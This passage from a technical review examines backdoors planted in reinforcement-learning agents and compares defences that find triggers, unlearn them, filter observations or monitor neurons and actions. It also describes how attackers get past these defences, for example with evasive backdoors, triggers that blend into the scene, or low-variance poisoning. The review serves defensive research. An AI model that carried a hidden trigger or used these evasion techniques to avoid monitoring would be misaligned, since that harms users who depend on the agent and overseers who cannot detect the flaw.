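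According to Ma and colleagues, SAM strengthens the backdoor's gradients and moves the backdoor to a flat region, where it can withstand small changes to the weights. Light fine-tuning might therefore be less likely to remove it. Setting a neuron to zero is a much larger change. Their experiments measured how well backdoors took hold but did not test how well a defender could remove them.

Backdoor training without SAM usually makes the loss much sharper. The range of sharpness values during training was about seven times as wide as in normal training, and Ma and colleagues suggest treating sudden jumps as a warning sign. That would help someone who trains an agent in an environment they don't fully trust, but a user who downloads a finished policy can't watch its training. A single threshold would also be hard to set, because sharpness ranged from about −2 to 3 in one experiment and from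 about −26,000 to 36,000 in another.

### How quickly a cleaned network relearns its backdoor

A low attack success rate right after a repair doesn't show that the backdoor is gone. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, cleaned backdoored image classifiers with five leading methods, then trained them further on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. Within five passes through these images, all the cleaned networks had regained much of their backdoor. A network that had never had a backdoor barely learned one from the same training, so the cleaned networks must have kept something from the original attack.

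Two of the five methods resemble parts of BIRD's repair. Adversarial Neuron Pruning deletes suspect neurons, but the attack success rate of the networks it had cleaned rose again by about 82 percentage points on average. Feature shift tuning resets the whole last layer and retrains the network so that the new weights differ from the old ones, but the attack success rate of its networks rose again by about 85 points. Deleting or resetting neurons therefore doesn't guarantee that a backdoor won't return.

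Retraining on the true trigger with correct labels worked far better. On CIFAR-10, with 5% of the original training data poisoned, it left a ResNet-18 with an average attack success rate of 1.3%, which rose only to 2.2% after the further training. One of the five methods uses a reconstructed trigger instead, as BIRD does, and its repairs were less durable. Min and colleagues conclude that reconstructions still miss some of what the network learned about the trigger.

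To examine how far each repair had moved the network from its backdoored state, they also mixed the weights of the backdoored and cleaned networks in different proportions. With the usual repairs, the attack success rate rose above 20% once the backdoored network made up more than about half of the mix. After retraining on the true trigger, it stayed low until the backdoored share passed 80%. The usual repairs had stopped as soon as the trigger no longer worked, which left the network close to its backdoored state.

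Min and colleagues' remedy, *path-aware minimisation*, pushes the network further away. It resembles SAM, but the temporary step goes towards the backdoored weights $w_0$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla L\!\left(w + \rho\,\frac{w_0 - w}{\|w_0 - w\|}\right).$$

The backdoor is stronger at that point, so the reconstructed trigger still causes errors and training continues to correct them. In the same ResNet-18 tests, the attack success rate was 2.2% after the repair and 4.6% after the further training. Accuracy on clean images fell by about two percentage points, and a larger step $\rho$ reduces it further. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of images, the attack success rate rose from 1.6% to 7.5% after the further training, so some of the backdoor could still return.

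Neither Min and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues tested agents repaired by BIRD, so their results don't show how quickly such an agent would relearn its backdoor. Classifiers repaired by a reset or by retraining on a reconstructed trigger relearned their backdoors, but BIRD combines the two methods, so its repairs could last longer. A test would have to expose three kinds of agent to the same small number of poisoned frames: those repaired by BIRD, those retrained on the true trigger, and those that never had a backdoor. The clean agents are needed because TrojDRL can plant a new backdoor with very few poisoned frames, so a repaired agent would have to learn the backdoor faster than a clean one to show that part of the original remained.

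Min and colleagues' networks relearned their backdoors from images that carried the trigger, so these results don't suggest that a backdoor would return during use or during further training on clean data. A repaired agent would be at risk if its owner continued to train it in the same compromised simulator or against opponents from the same supplier. An owner who plans to do so could add path-aware minimisation to BIRD's retraining, because the method needs only the backdoored weights and a reconstructed trigger, which BIRD's defender already has.

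## How do PolicyCleanse and SHINE find and unlearn triggers?

Like BIRD, PolicyCleanse and SHINE reconstruct a trigger and retrain the agent, but they don't reset any neurons. BIRD searches for the trigger in a clean simulator where it has never appeared. PolicyCleanse trains an opponent to make the suspicious agent fail, which is possible only in games where the defender controls the opponent. SHINE analyzes recordings of games that the agent lost, so it works only after the trigger has caused some losses.

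| | BIRD | PolicyCleanse | SHINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Clean | A two-player game with an opponent the defender controls | The one where the agent is in use, which the attacker can also reach |
| Must the true trigger have appeared? | No | No | Yes |
| What guides the search | The value network's predictions | The agent's rewards during play | Lost games |
| Triggers covered | Perturbation and opponent-action | Opponent-action | Perturbation and opponent-action |
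| Help when the restored trigger is imperfect | Resetting neurons | Training on many restored triggers | The true trigger keeps appearing during retraining |

### An opponent that learns to make the agent fail

Guo and colleagues built PolicyCleanse for BackdooRL and its variants. The agent under test stays fixed while a second policy, the probing opponent, learns which moves make it collapse. Each training game has three stages:

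1. The probing opponent makes $N$ moves, 10 against a humanoid or 40 against an ant. At each step, its reward is the negative of the agent's reward.
2. It stands still for 50 more steps while the defender watches the agent.
3. If the agent collapses, the opponent gets the game's reward for a win (+1,000). Otherwise it gets the penalty for a loss (−1,000). A humanoid collapses by falling over. An ant counts as collapsed if its total reward during the wait is an extreme outlier compared with its usual results.

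PPO trains the opponent to maximise

$$-\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t R_T(t) + \gamma^N R_{\text{end}},$$

where $R_T(t)$ is the agent's reward at step $t$ and $R_{\text{end}}$ is the final +1,000 or −1,000. With $\gamma = 0.995$, a win after ten moves is worth about 951 at the first move, so even the earliest moves get nearly full credit for a collapse.

The wait gives a triggered agent time to fail, and detection improved as the wait grew to 50 steps. It probably also prevents false alarms. An opponent trained against a fixed agent can learn to beat it even when the agent has no backdoor, and Wang and colleagues adapted an attack of this kind to train their losing agent. But an opponent that stops after ten moves has little chance of knocking over a humanoid without a backdoor.

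BackdooRL's original trigger is standing still, so the wait could set off the backdoor by itself, and almost any opening moves would seem to work. The defender would correctly flag the agent but might identify the wrong moves as the trigger. Guo and colleagues gave each backdoored agent its own random trigger moves, so their tests mostly avoid this problem.

A search through sequences of continuous joint movements sounds hopeless, but the opponent doesn't have to find the exact trigger. Guo, Li and Liu (2022), in *Backdoor Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the work, changed the true trigger moves by random amounts and found that the agent's failure rate fell only gradually as the changes grew. Moves that roughly resemble the trigger therefore already make the agent fail some of the time, and PPO can improve on them. (Chen, Chin and colleagues later replaced the trained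 opponent with a tree search.)

The same trigger doesn't work from every starting position, so Guo and colleagues train a separate opponent for each of many random positions. They flag the agent if any opponent finds a trigger.

### How reliably PolicyCleanse detects backdoors

With enough starting positions, PolicyCleanse correctly classified every agent in its tests. In three of the four games, it detected about 80% of the backdoored agents from a single starting position. With three, it detected all of them in every game. Independent searches would give roughly this result, since three searches that each miss 20% of the time would all miss only 0.8% of the time.

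Some backdoors need many more searches to detect. Across all the variants tested, the search succeeded from as few as 11.6% of starting positions for ants and 36.6% for humanoids. The lowest figures presumably come from agents whose backdoor makes them stand still or move at random. These agents fail less often than BackdooRL's and were harder to detect. If searches are independent and each has an 11.6% chance of success, three would detect only 31% of backdoored agents, and detecting 99% would take 38.

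More searches also give a clean agent more chances to fail, but none of the clean agents did. This is a stronger detection result than BIRD's in You Shall Not Pass, where BIRD scored no better than flagging every policy would. The two methods were tested on different sets of agents, so the comparison isn't direct.

An attacker who knows about PolicyCleanse can evade it by making the agent fail less badly. Guo and colleagues got past the detector this way in all four games, but the attack became at least 19.6% less effective. The triggered agents did hardly worse than clean ones in every game except the race between humanoids, where the evasive backdoor presumably still did some harm. The agents also took 14% to 59% longer to fail, which would give a human operator more time to step in.

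### Correcting the agent's moves

To repair the agent, the defender collects games in which a restored trigger made it fail. At each step, the defender replaces the agent's action with the one that leads to the highest total reward from then on. The defender can find these actions through further reinforcement learning, or take them from a clean agent if one is available. The defender then trains the suspicious agent to imitate a mix of the corrected games and normal games it played against itself.

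Guo and colleagues rejected the simpler approach of training the agent against the probing opponent because it takes a lot of computation, makes the agent worse against normal opponents and needs a value network, which suppliers seldom release. Imitation also shows the agent the better actions directly, so it doesn't have to discover them by trial and error.

Restored triggers are imperfect here too, and the repair relies on having many of them. Different starting positions lead to different restored trigger moves, and in the humanoid games these clustered close to the true ones. An agent that learns to play well against all of them has a good chance of coping with the true trigger, because it has practised against many similar moves.

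The argument is weaker for ant agents, where the true trigger lay on the boundary between the restored triggers and ordinary moves. Repairing an ant agent also worked less well with more than about 1,000 restored triggers, while 1,500 were enough for the best results in the other games.

The evidence for removal is much thinner than the evidence for detection. Guo and colleagues report that their repair beat fine-tuning on normal games by at least 3% in win rate. Fine-tuning is a weak baseline, since it raised the You Shall Not Pass agent's win rate under the trigger by only 6.8 percentage points in Wang and colleagues' own tests. Beating that by three points would give a mitigation rate of just 0.30, so a minimum margin of 3% doesn't establish that the backdoors are gone. The margin may be larger in some games, and in the earlier version of the work the repaired ant agent did better than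 a clean one against an opponent that showed the trigger.

### Learning the trigger from lost games

Yuan and Guo designed SHINE for a defender who has no clean environment, which they argue can be very hard to build. A realistic driving simulator, for example, would probably have to come from a specialist company, and an attacker could also get access to it. Their defender works in the environment where the agent is already in use, without knowing whether, when or where the trigger appears.

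SHINE finds the trigger in four steps:

1. Run the agent and record its games, together with the total reward or the result of each.
2. Find the time steps that best explain why the agent failed.
3. Find the few input features, such as pixels, that drive the agent's actions at those steps.
4. Average the values of those features to get the restored trigger.

The second step uses EDGE, an existing method for explaining agents' behaviour. EDGE trains a model to predict each game's result from a weighted sum over its time steps,

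$$\hat{y} = \sum_t w_t f_t,$$

where $f_t$ is a learned summary of step $t$ and $w_t$ is its weight. In a lost game, the steps with the largest weights are the most likely to contain the trigger.

For the third step, SHINE looks for a mask $m$ that hides as much of the input as possible without changing what the agent does. Each feature $j$ stays visible with probability $\theta_j$, and the search maximises

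$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t \odot m)\right] - \lambda R(\theta),$$

where $a_t$ is the action the agent originally took, $\odot$ multiplies each feature by its mask value of 0 or 1, and $R$ penalises masks that leave too much visible.

Suppose a Breakout agent moves left on every frame that contains the patch, wherever the ball is. If the mask hides everything except the patch, the agent still moves left. If it hides the patch and leaves the ball, the agent follows the ball, so its action often changes. SHINE also uses the same mask for all the selected frames. The patch stays in one corner, but the ball moves, so a mask that always showed the ball would have to leave much of the screen visible.

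The search for a mask follows gradients back through the policy, so unlike BIRD's search it needs the policy's weights.

For an opponent-action trigger, SHINE selects consecutive time steps and averages the relevant features at each step over many games. The resulting sequence of states represents the opponent's moves.

The repair depends on finding the right time steps. When Yuan and Guo skipped EDGE and computed the mask from all the recorded frames, the repaired Pong agent averaged 0.109 with the trigger present, compared with 0.728 for the full method. Its score without the trigger fell to −0.023, from 0.680 before any repair. Most frames contain no trigger, so a mask computed from all of them probably picks out features that the agent needs for normal play.

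SHINE needs fairly few failures to repair an agent. With 20 lost games and 180 successful ones, the repaired Pong agent still averaged 0.698 when the trigger was present. But 20 failures could be far too many for a self-driving car, and an attacker who saved the trigger for a single crash would leave SHINE with almost nothing to learn from. Yuan and Guo describe a trigger that appears at 10% of time steps as very infrequent, but it would appear about 100 times in a 1,000-step game.

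### Retraining while the attacker is still active

SHINE retrains the agent in the same environment, where the true trigger keeps appearing, so the agent practices against it directly. This practice, which neither BIRD nor PolicyCleanse can provide, is probably why SHINE doesn't need a neuron reset. Retraining on the true trigger also gave the most durable repairs in Min and colleagues' classifier experiments.

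SHINE uses the restored trigger differently. It sorts frames into clean and poisoned ones by checking whether the selected pixels match the trigger. The KL limit on clean frames works as in BIRD and relies on the same flawed theorem. A second KL limit, on all frames, keeps the updates small.

If a poor restored trigger makes SHINE mistake poisoned frames for clean ones, the first limit preserves the poisoned action on them.

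The experiments suggest that this sorting matters a lot. Yuan and Guo measured how well each restored trigger overlapped with the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Pong, SHINE scored 0.998 and FeatureRE, a method that reconstructs triggers for image classifiers, scored 0.936. After the same retraining, the agent averaged 0.728 with SHINE's trigger but 0.124 with FeatureRE's. STRIP, which identifies inputs that contain a trigger, had a lower overlap score of 0.853, but its agent averaged 0.624. Overlap alone evidently doesn't predict how well the repair works, and using a trigger that looks nearly right may still result in badly sorted frames.

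### How much performance SHINE recovered

Yuan and Guo compared SHINE with direct retraining, which runs PPO in the poisoned environment without a restored trigger or KL limits. The Atari results are average scores, and the other results are win rates.

| Scenario | No defence, with trigger | Direct retraining, with trigger | SHINE, with trigger | Without trigger, before → after SHINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
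| Pong | −0.010 | 0.032 | 0.728 | 0.680 → 0.734 |
| Breakout | 16.4 | 20.4 | 28.6 | 22.3 → 25.4 |
| Space Invaders | 108 | 639 | 833 | 685 → 835 |
| StarCraft, QMIX | 19.6% | 82.6% | 99.1% | 99.6% → 99.2% |
| StarCraft, COMA | 62.0% | 88.9% | 92.3% | 96.3% → 97.0% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 17.9% | 27.8% | 48.2% | 49.8% → 49.5% |
| Sumo, humanoids | 10.4% | 23.6% | 32.4% | 29.3% → 33.5% |
| Run to Goal, ants | 16.2% | 37.6% | 52.4% | 52.0% → 52.9% |

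SHINE's mitigation rate is at least 0.88 in every scenario. Direct retraining, in which the agent only practices against the true trigger, has a mitigation rate of 0.92 in Space Invaders. In You Shall Not Pass it reaches only 0.31, compared with 0.95 for SHINE, and in Pong it barely mitigates the backdoor. It also lowers the Pong agent's score without the trigger from 0.680 to 0.286, so SHINE's KL limits seem to help preserve performance when the trigger is absent.

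The results for opponent-action triggers are as good as those for patch triggers, but the only opponent action tested was standing still for a few steps. Yu and colleagues warn that defences tied to particular trigger patterns can fail when the trigger is a longer sequence of behaviour.

The Breakout result is weak evidence about backdoors, because the trigger hurt clean and backdoored agents about equally. In Yuan and Guo's tests, a clean Breakout agent scored 27.5 without the trigger and 19.5 with it, a drop of 29%, while the backdoored agent's score dropped by 27%. The loss may reflect a general weakness of Breakout agents more than a planted backdoor. SHINE then raised the backdoored agent's score under the trigger well above its original score without it, which suggests that the agent benefited from more training. In the other scenarios, clean agents hardly reacted to the trigger.

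SHINE did little harm to clean agents. Without the trigger, the largest relative drop in score was in Breakout, from 27.5 to 26.3, and most scores barely changed. Yuan and Guo conclude that users can apply SHINE to any agent without first deciding whether it has a backdoor. Users then don't have to choose a detection threshold, although they might still want to know whether the supplier is dishonest. SHINE takes about 17 hours on one GPU, 12 to find the trigger and 5 to retrain.

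SHINE needs some clean frames for its KL limit. When the trigger appeared on every frame, Yuan and Guo had to blank out the restored trigger to imitate clean frames. Without the trigger, the repaired Pong agent then scored 0.705 instead of 0.734, and the repaired Breakout agent scored 20.4 instead of 25.4. The Breakout agent's 20.4 is lower than its score before the repair.

### Attempts to get around SHINE

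An attacker could evade blanking by using a trigger made of black pixels, since these already have a value of zero and setting them to zero changes nothing. To counter this, Yuan and Guo fill the area with the average pixel values from the recorded frames, and blur these in case the attacker has used average values as the trigger. In Pong, the repaired agents averaged 0.725 against a black trigger and 0.727 against an average-valued one, about the same as against the usual patch.

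They also varied the trigger's shape and size. SHINE recovered all of these triggers almost exactly, with overlap scores of at least 0.959, but the repaired agents' scores ranged from 0.548 to 0.818. The worst result came from a 4×4 square that SHINE had recovered with an overlap of 0.998, so the quality of the recovered trigger can't explain all of the variation.

A trigger that moves around the screen would be harder to find, because SHINE looks for one mask that fits every selected frame. Yuan and Guo tried to plant such a backdoor in Pong, but it lowered the agent's score by only 30.3% in the targeted version and 1.2% in the untargeted one. They propose computing a separate mask for each frame if someone makes the attack work. They did not test an attack on the explanation method, such as one that makes EDGE select the wrong time steps. Vulnerability to such an attack could be a serious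 weakness, because the repair went badly without EDGE.

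## Can an agent be protected without changing its weights?

A defender can also leave the policy's weights unchanged and guard the agent while it runs. The guard either removes the trigger from the agent's observations, or monitors the agent and intervenes when it detects something unusual. This avoids retraining, and some guards work without access to the weights. But the backdoor stays in the network, so the guard has to catch the trigger every time it appears.

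### Filtering what the agent sees

The top left corner of a Breakout screen never changes in normal play, so a defender could blank out anything that appears there without knowing that it is a trigger. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a general filter:

1. Let the suspicious policy play the clean game and save $n$ observations, each a list of $D$ numbers.
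2. Find the directions in which these observations vary, and the variance $\lambda_i$ along each. A direction can be a single pixel or a combination of many.
3. Keep the $d$ directions with the largest variances. Together they form the *safe subspace*.
4. During use, remove the part of each observation that lies outside the safe subspace, and give the policy what is left.

Suppose a screen has only two pixels. One lights up when the ball passes, and the other is always 0. Only the first pixel varies, so it alone forms the safe subspace. If a trigger changes the observation from (1, 0) to (1, 1), the filter changes it back to (1, 0).

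Bharti and colleagues tested the filter on two Atari games. In Boxing, the agent reads 32 numbers from the game's memory instead of the screen, and the trigger changes an unused number from 0 to 255. The filter kept 24 directions and restored the agent's normal score with no more than 24 clean observations. In Breakout, the agent sees four frames of 84×84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and the trigger is a 6×6 patch. The filter kept about 20,000 directions and again restored the normal score, but it needed tens of thousands of clean observations.

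The number of directions kept, $d$, must be large enough to preserve the details that the agent needs but small enough to exclude the trigger. Bharti and colleagues put the cut-off where the variances dropped sharply.

### What the guarantee assumes

Bharti and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward the filtered agent can lose when the trigger is present:

$$V^* - V_{\text{filtered}} \le \frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i=d+1}^{D}\lambda_i} + \epsilon.$$

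Here $V^*$ is the best possible total reward in the clean environment, and $V_{\text{filtered}}$ is the total reward the filtered agent earns when the trigger is present. The square root measures the ordinary detail that the filter removes. The error $\epsilon$ comes from estimating the safe subspace from a limited sample and shrinks as the sample grows.

The trigger itself doesn't appear in the bound, because the proof assumes that it lies entirely outside the safe subspace. The filter then gives exactly the same result with and without the trigger, so the policy can't react to it. The proof has other conditions too:

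- The policy plays optimally in the clean environment.
- Its action probabilities change gradually. If an observation moves by a distance $x$, they change by at most $Lx$ in total.
- Observations with the trigger are not too large on average.
- Clean observations contain few extreme values, and there is a clear gap between the variances the filter keeps and those it discards.

Even when all this holds, the bound guarantees little in a game like Breakout. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, no policy can earn more than 100 in total. The Breakout filter discarded about 8,200 directions, each with an estimated variance below $10^{-10}$, so the first term could be as large as $9L$. At that size, the bound is useless if $L$ is above 11. The required sample size is a bigger problem, which Bharti and colleagues summarise as growing with $D/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$. For $\epsilon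 = 10$, this comes to 28 billion observations before the other factors are included. The filter used about 33,000, so the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

Later reruns differ on how much the filter harms normal play. In Yu and colleagues' tests, it cut the Breakout agent's clean score from 445.3 to 212.2. Chen, Chin and colleagues, who used a different scoring scale, saw a smaller drop, from 22.93 to 21.46. Different choices of $d$ could produce such a gap.

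### Triggers that look like part of the scene

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, tested the assumption about where the trigger lies by using a missing brick in the Breakout wall as the trigger. The rules of the game make that gap practically impossible, but bricks often disappear in normal play, so their pixels vary a lot and belong to the safe subspace. The filter only checks whether each direction normally varies and does not check whether the whole picture could occur.

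Vyas and colleagues found that the filter didn't help against this trigger, no matter how many clean observations they gave it, and changing $d$ made little difference. The filter was also slow. Filtering one Breakout frame with a full projection matrix takes about 800 million multiplications, and in their tests the procedure ran for several days, longer than it took to train the agent.

Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, measured how the filter fails as more of the trigger moves into the safe subspace. Their agents manage a mobile phone network. Each observation contains eight measurements, such as data rate and signal strength, over 20 time steps, and the filter keeps 20 of the 160 directions. When the researchers confined the triggers to the discarded directions, the filter recovered all the lost reward for four attacks. Most of that result is mathematically guaranteed,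 because the filter removes anything that lies in those directions.

They then let the triggers change the measurements freely. The table gives $\eta$, the share of each trigger's length that lay outside the safe subspace. By Pythagoras's theorem, the share left after filtering is $\sqrt{1-\eta^2}$.

| Attack | Outside the safe subspace | Left after filtering | Reward recovered by the filter | Reward recovered by an autoencoder |
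|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 74% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 89% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 93% | 0.0% | 100% |

An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. Uddin and colleagues trained theirs on clean measurements, so it tends to rebuild any input as something normal. Unlike the filter, it can learn which combinations of measurements usually occur together.

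The task is too easy for the autoencoder's strong results to show much. The agent has only two actions, one that keeps the service running and one that harms it. A guard that replaced every observation with the same average reading would probably do just as well. That guard would be useless in Breakout, because the agent has to see where the ball is.

Uddin and colleagues also tried to detect triggers by measuring how much of an observation the filter removed. This worked almost perfectly for the confined triggers, but was close to guessing for TrojDRL and Q-Incept once the triggers could change the measurements freely. A small neural network separated clean from triggered observations perfectly, but it needed labelled examples of both, and a defender doesn't have triggered ones.

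### Watching the neurons

A trigger that looks ordinary on the screen still has to change what the network does, so Vyas and colleagues looked for it in the activity of the policy's neurons. They used a small grid world in which an agent has to walk to a goal while avoiding lava squares. Their trigger was a cross made of lava squares, which made the backdoored agent walk into the lava. Without the trigger, the backdoored agent succeeded in about 95% of episodes, as did a clean agent.

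Some neurons responded quite differently to the cross than to the goal, so Vyas and colleagues built a simple detector. They recorded 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes and noted the range containing the middle 96% of each neuron's activations. The detector counts how many activations fall outside these ranges and flags the episode if there are too many. On an ordinary step, about 4% of the 64 neurons, or two to three, should fall outside their ranges.

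The best version caught 92% of the episodes with the trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of the clean ones, for an F1 score of 0.94. If only one episode in 100 contained the trigger, about three quarters of the alarms would be false. Vyas and colleagues used triggered episodes to choose among nine sets of ranges and 80 thresholds. A defender with only clean episodes could set the false alarm rate but couldn't check which version catches the most triggers.

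The detector needs access to the network's internals, and it only raises an alarm. It judges whole episodes, so the agent may already have entered the lava before the alarm is raised. Vyas and colleagues suggest that control could pass to a human when the alarm is raised, which would require a version that works during the episode.

### Watching the actions

Yu and colleagues' BehaviorGuard ignores the trigger and looks only at the policy's action probabilities. At each time step $t$, it calculates a drift score,

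$$B_t = \frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_K^2}{2}, \qquad z_k = \frac{p_k - m_k}{s_k + \epsilon},$$

where $K$ is the number of actions, $p_k$ is the probability of action $k$ at that step, and $m_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean play. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose an agent normally gives an action a probability of 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If a trigger raises it to 0.99, that action alone adds about 1,180 to the score.

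To judge a whole run, BehaviorGuard combines the average drift score with the share of time steps whose scores would be rare in clean play. It flags the run if the result is above the 95th percentile for clean runs, so it should flag about 5% of clean runs. In Atari games, its AUROC was above 0.90 (guessing gives 0.5). In the two-player games, backdoored agents' drift scores were unusually uniform instead of unusually spread out. Yu and colleagues added a measure of how quickly the pattern of scores changes, which raised the AUROC from 0.80–0.84 to 0.96–0.98.

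The drift score can detect actions that are unusual overall, but not ordinary actions taken at the wrong moment, because $m_k$ and $s_k$ are averages over the whole game and don't depend on what the agent sees. If an agent moves left with probability 0.99 on half of all frames and right with probability 0.99 on the rest, every clean frame scores almost exactly 1. A frame with a trigger that makes the agent move left with probability 0.99 when the ball is on the right gets the same score.

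Yu and colleagues say that backdoored policies drift even when no trigger is present. Detecting this drift requires statistics from a different, clean policy, since a policy can't drift from its own average. Someone who has downloaded a single suspicious policy may have nothing to compare it with, and two clean agents may also play differently.

BehaviorGuard can also intervene. Before use, the defender lists the most common action at each time step of clean play. If the drift score exceeds its own 95th percentile for five steps in a row, the guard starts replacing the agent's action with the listed one, with probability 0.5 at each step. When the list runs out, the guard starts again from the beginning. In TrojDRL's Breakout tests, an agent lost a life only after 20 or more patched frames, so a five-step delay should be short enough there.

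The list gives the agent's usual action at step 400, whatever is on the screen. That could work if every game goes much the same way. Atari games have little randomness, and a policy that always picks its most likely action may play nearly the same game each time, so the list would resemble a recording of a good game. Even then, a few wrong moves could put the game out of step with the recording. The approach seems unlikely to suit environments that vary much from run to run, such as driving, where the most common action 40 seconds into a trip is no guide to what to do when a pedestrian steps out. It would make more sense to index the list by situation and look up what the agent did in the most similar clean state.

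Yet BehaviorGuard also did well in the two-player games, where the opponent's moves vary. In You Shall Not Pass, it raised the win rate under the trigger from 18.3% to 47.8%, close to the 48.7% without a trigger. This improvement is hard to explain, since a humanoid that copies joint movements from another moment should tend to fall over. These games also use continuous actions, but the drift score assumes a fixed set of actions, and Yu and colleagues list continuous actions as future work. Perhaps any interruption of the losing behaviour helps; substituting random actions would be a simple test. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that new opponents may require fresh statistics, and they have not tested attackers who try to keep drift low.

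### Judging each step in its context

PolicyGuard, by Guo and Huang, checks the observation and the action together, so it could detect a move to the left when the ball is on the right. It uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives each prediction a variance, which is small for inputs similar to the training data and larger for unfamiliar ones. Guo and Huang train the model on 20,000 clean episodes to predict final rewards, but use only the variance, as a warning signal.

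The model compares each step with a set of reference points $z_i$ that summarise clean play. The similarity between a step $x$ and a reference point is

$$k(x, z_i) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-z_i\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $\ell$ sets the scale. With a single reference point, and ignoring the model's uncertainty about its value there, the variance is $1-k^2$. It is 0 at the point itself, 0.63 at a distance of $\ell$ and 0.98 at $2\ell$.

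The model needs a complete episode, but a guard has to decide before the episode ends. PolicyGuard therefore builds *pseudo-trajectories* by joining the episode so far to the remaining steps of each of many recorded clean episodes. It calculates the variance for each combination and averages the middle half of the results. Around 64 combinations were enough.

Guo and Huang present a theorem that triggered steps have higher variance than clean ones. It assumes that triggered steps lie further from the reference points, which is most of what a defender would want to know. The proof also contains a mistake, since a step further from every reference point can have lower variance. For example, with $\ell = 1$ and reference points at $(-0.25, 0)$ and $(0.25, 0)$, a clean step at $(0, 1)$ is 1.03 from both, and a triggered step at $(1.3, 0)$ is 1.05 and 1.55 away. Without the term for the model's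 uncertainty at the reference points, the variance is 0.63 for the clean step and 0.47 for the triggered one. The triggered step has lower variance because it lies in line with the reference points, which give the model more information about that direction.

The experiments are more convincing. PolicyGuard's average AUROC was 0.856 for perturbation triggers and 0.859 for opponent-action triggers. STRIP scored higher on perturbation triggers (0.900), but it needs the policy's action probabilities, while PolicyGuard needs only the actions. This difference matters more for hard-coded backdoors, in which an if-statement switches the agent to a separate failing policy. STRIP's score fell to 0.482 on these, while PolicyGuard scored 0.868 and 0.878 for the two types of trigger.

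Guo and Huang counted only the first four steps after each trigger because their agents needed at least seven bad steps to fail, so an alarm in that window could still prevent the failure. Against Q-Incept in Pong and Breakout, PolicyGuard caught about 75 to 80% of triggered steps but also flagged about 10% of clean ones. That would mean around 100 false alarms in a clean game of 1,000 steps, so a user would probably have to wait for several alarms close together before acting.

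The PolicyGuard paper also tests an attacker who knows about the defense and chooses poisoned actions with a normal variance. In two two-player games, the agent didn't learn the backdoor unless the attacker poisoned more than 40% of the data. Above 40%, the agent played noticeably worse without the trigger, and the variance under the trigger still rose. PolicyGuard only detects backdoors, so the user has to decide what the agent should do instead.

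### Searching for triggers and planning around them

Plan2Cleanse looks for harmful opponent moves before the agent goes into use. PolicyCleanse trains an opponent for this purpose, whereas Chen, Chin and colleagues use *Monte Carlo tree search*, a planning method that builds a tree of possible moves and spends most of its effort on the promising branches. In each round, the search does the following:

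1. It follows the tree of opponent moves it has already tried to a point where it can add a new one.
2. It picks the new move at random, or picks one that is closer to the best move found there than to any other move tried.
3. It simulates the agent's response and scores the sequence by how badly the agent does.
4. It passes the score back up the tree, keeping the best result for each branch instead of the average.

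Because the search keeps the best result, one failure in hundreds of attempts is enough to make it return to the same moves. That failure could be a fluke, so Chen, Chin and colleagues replay each candidate to check that it reliably makes the agent fail. The search found no triggers in clean agents.

The tests of the trigger search used two-player races and simulated wireless networks. In the networks, the agent controls the base stations, and the backdoors differ in how often the trigger works. The figures are the share of searches that found a trigger within 1,000 episodes.

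| Agent | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.030 | 0.609 | 0.997 |
| Ant | 0.586 | 0.595 | 0.946 |
| Wireless, trigger nearly always works | 0.013 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Wireless, trigger sometimes works | 0.020 | 0.484 | 0.906 |
| Wireless, trigger rarely works | 0.015 | 0.121 | 0.735 |

Plan2Cleanse's advantage is largest for the stealthiest wireless agents. PolicyCleanse could do better with more time, since it reached about 80% on the humanoid with 3,000 episodes in its original tests. On the ant, it did barely better than random moves. Tree search can also miss rare triggers, so Chen, Chin and colleagues suggest repeating it with different random seeds.

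During use, Plan2Cleanse checks whether the opponent's latest move is close to a known trigger. If it is, Plan2Cleanse simulates variations on the agent's own action and plays the one with the highest predicted reward. For the humanoid and the ant, each correction takes 2,000 simulated steps (500 simulations of four steps), so a trigger that requires 100 corrections would take 200,000. The wireless agents need only 50 steps per correction, which takes about 26 milliseconds and is fast enough for most of the network's control loops, which run every 10 milliseconds to one second.

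With Plan2Cleanse, the humanoid won 53.3% of its races under the trigger, compared with 39.7% with PolicyCleanse and 34.7% with no defence. A clean humanoid won 47.0%, so some of the gain probably comes from planning ahead, which might help any agent. Giving the clean agent the same planner would show how much. The ant won 31.3% of its races with Plan2Cleanse and 40.3% with PolicyCleanse, even though Plan2Cleanse found triggers far more often. Chen, Chin and colleagues think the ant's trigger behaviour is subtler and more spread out, and that planning four steps ahead may not be enough to detect it.

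### The price of leaving the backdoor in place

| Guard | What it reads from the agent | What else it needs | What it does about a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bharti and colleagues' filter | Observations | Clean play | Removes it from the observation |
| Vyas and colleagues' detector | Neuron activations | Clean play | Raises an alarm |
| BehaviorGuard | Action probabilities | Clean play | Sometimes substitutes a listed action |
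| PolicyGuard | Observations and actions | Clean play | Raises an alarm |
| Plan2Cleanse | Observations, actions and rewards | A simulator | Plans a different action |

Only Vyas and colleagues' detector needs access to the network's internals. The others could protect an agent that runs on the supplier's servers, provided the supplier also returns the data they take as input. BIRD's reset and retraining are not possible for such an agent.

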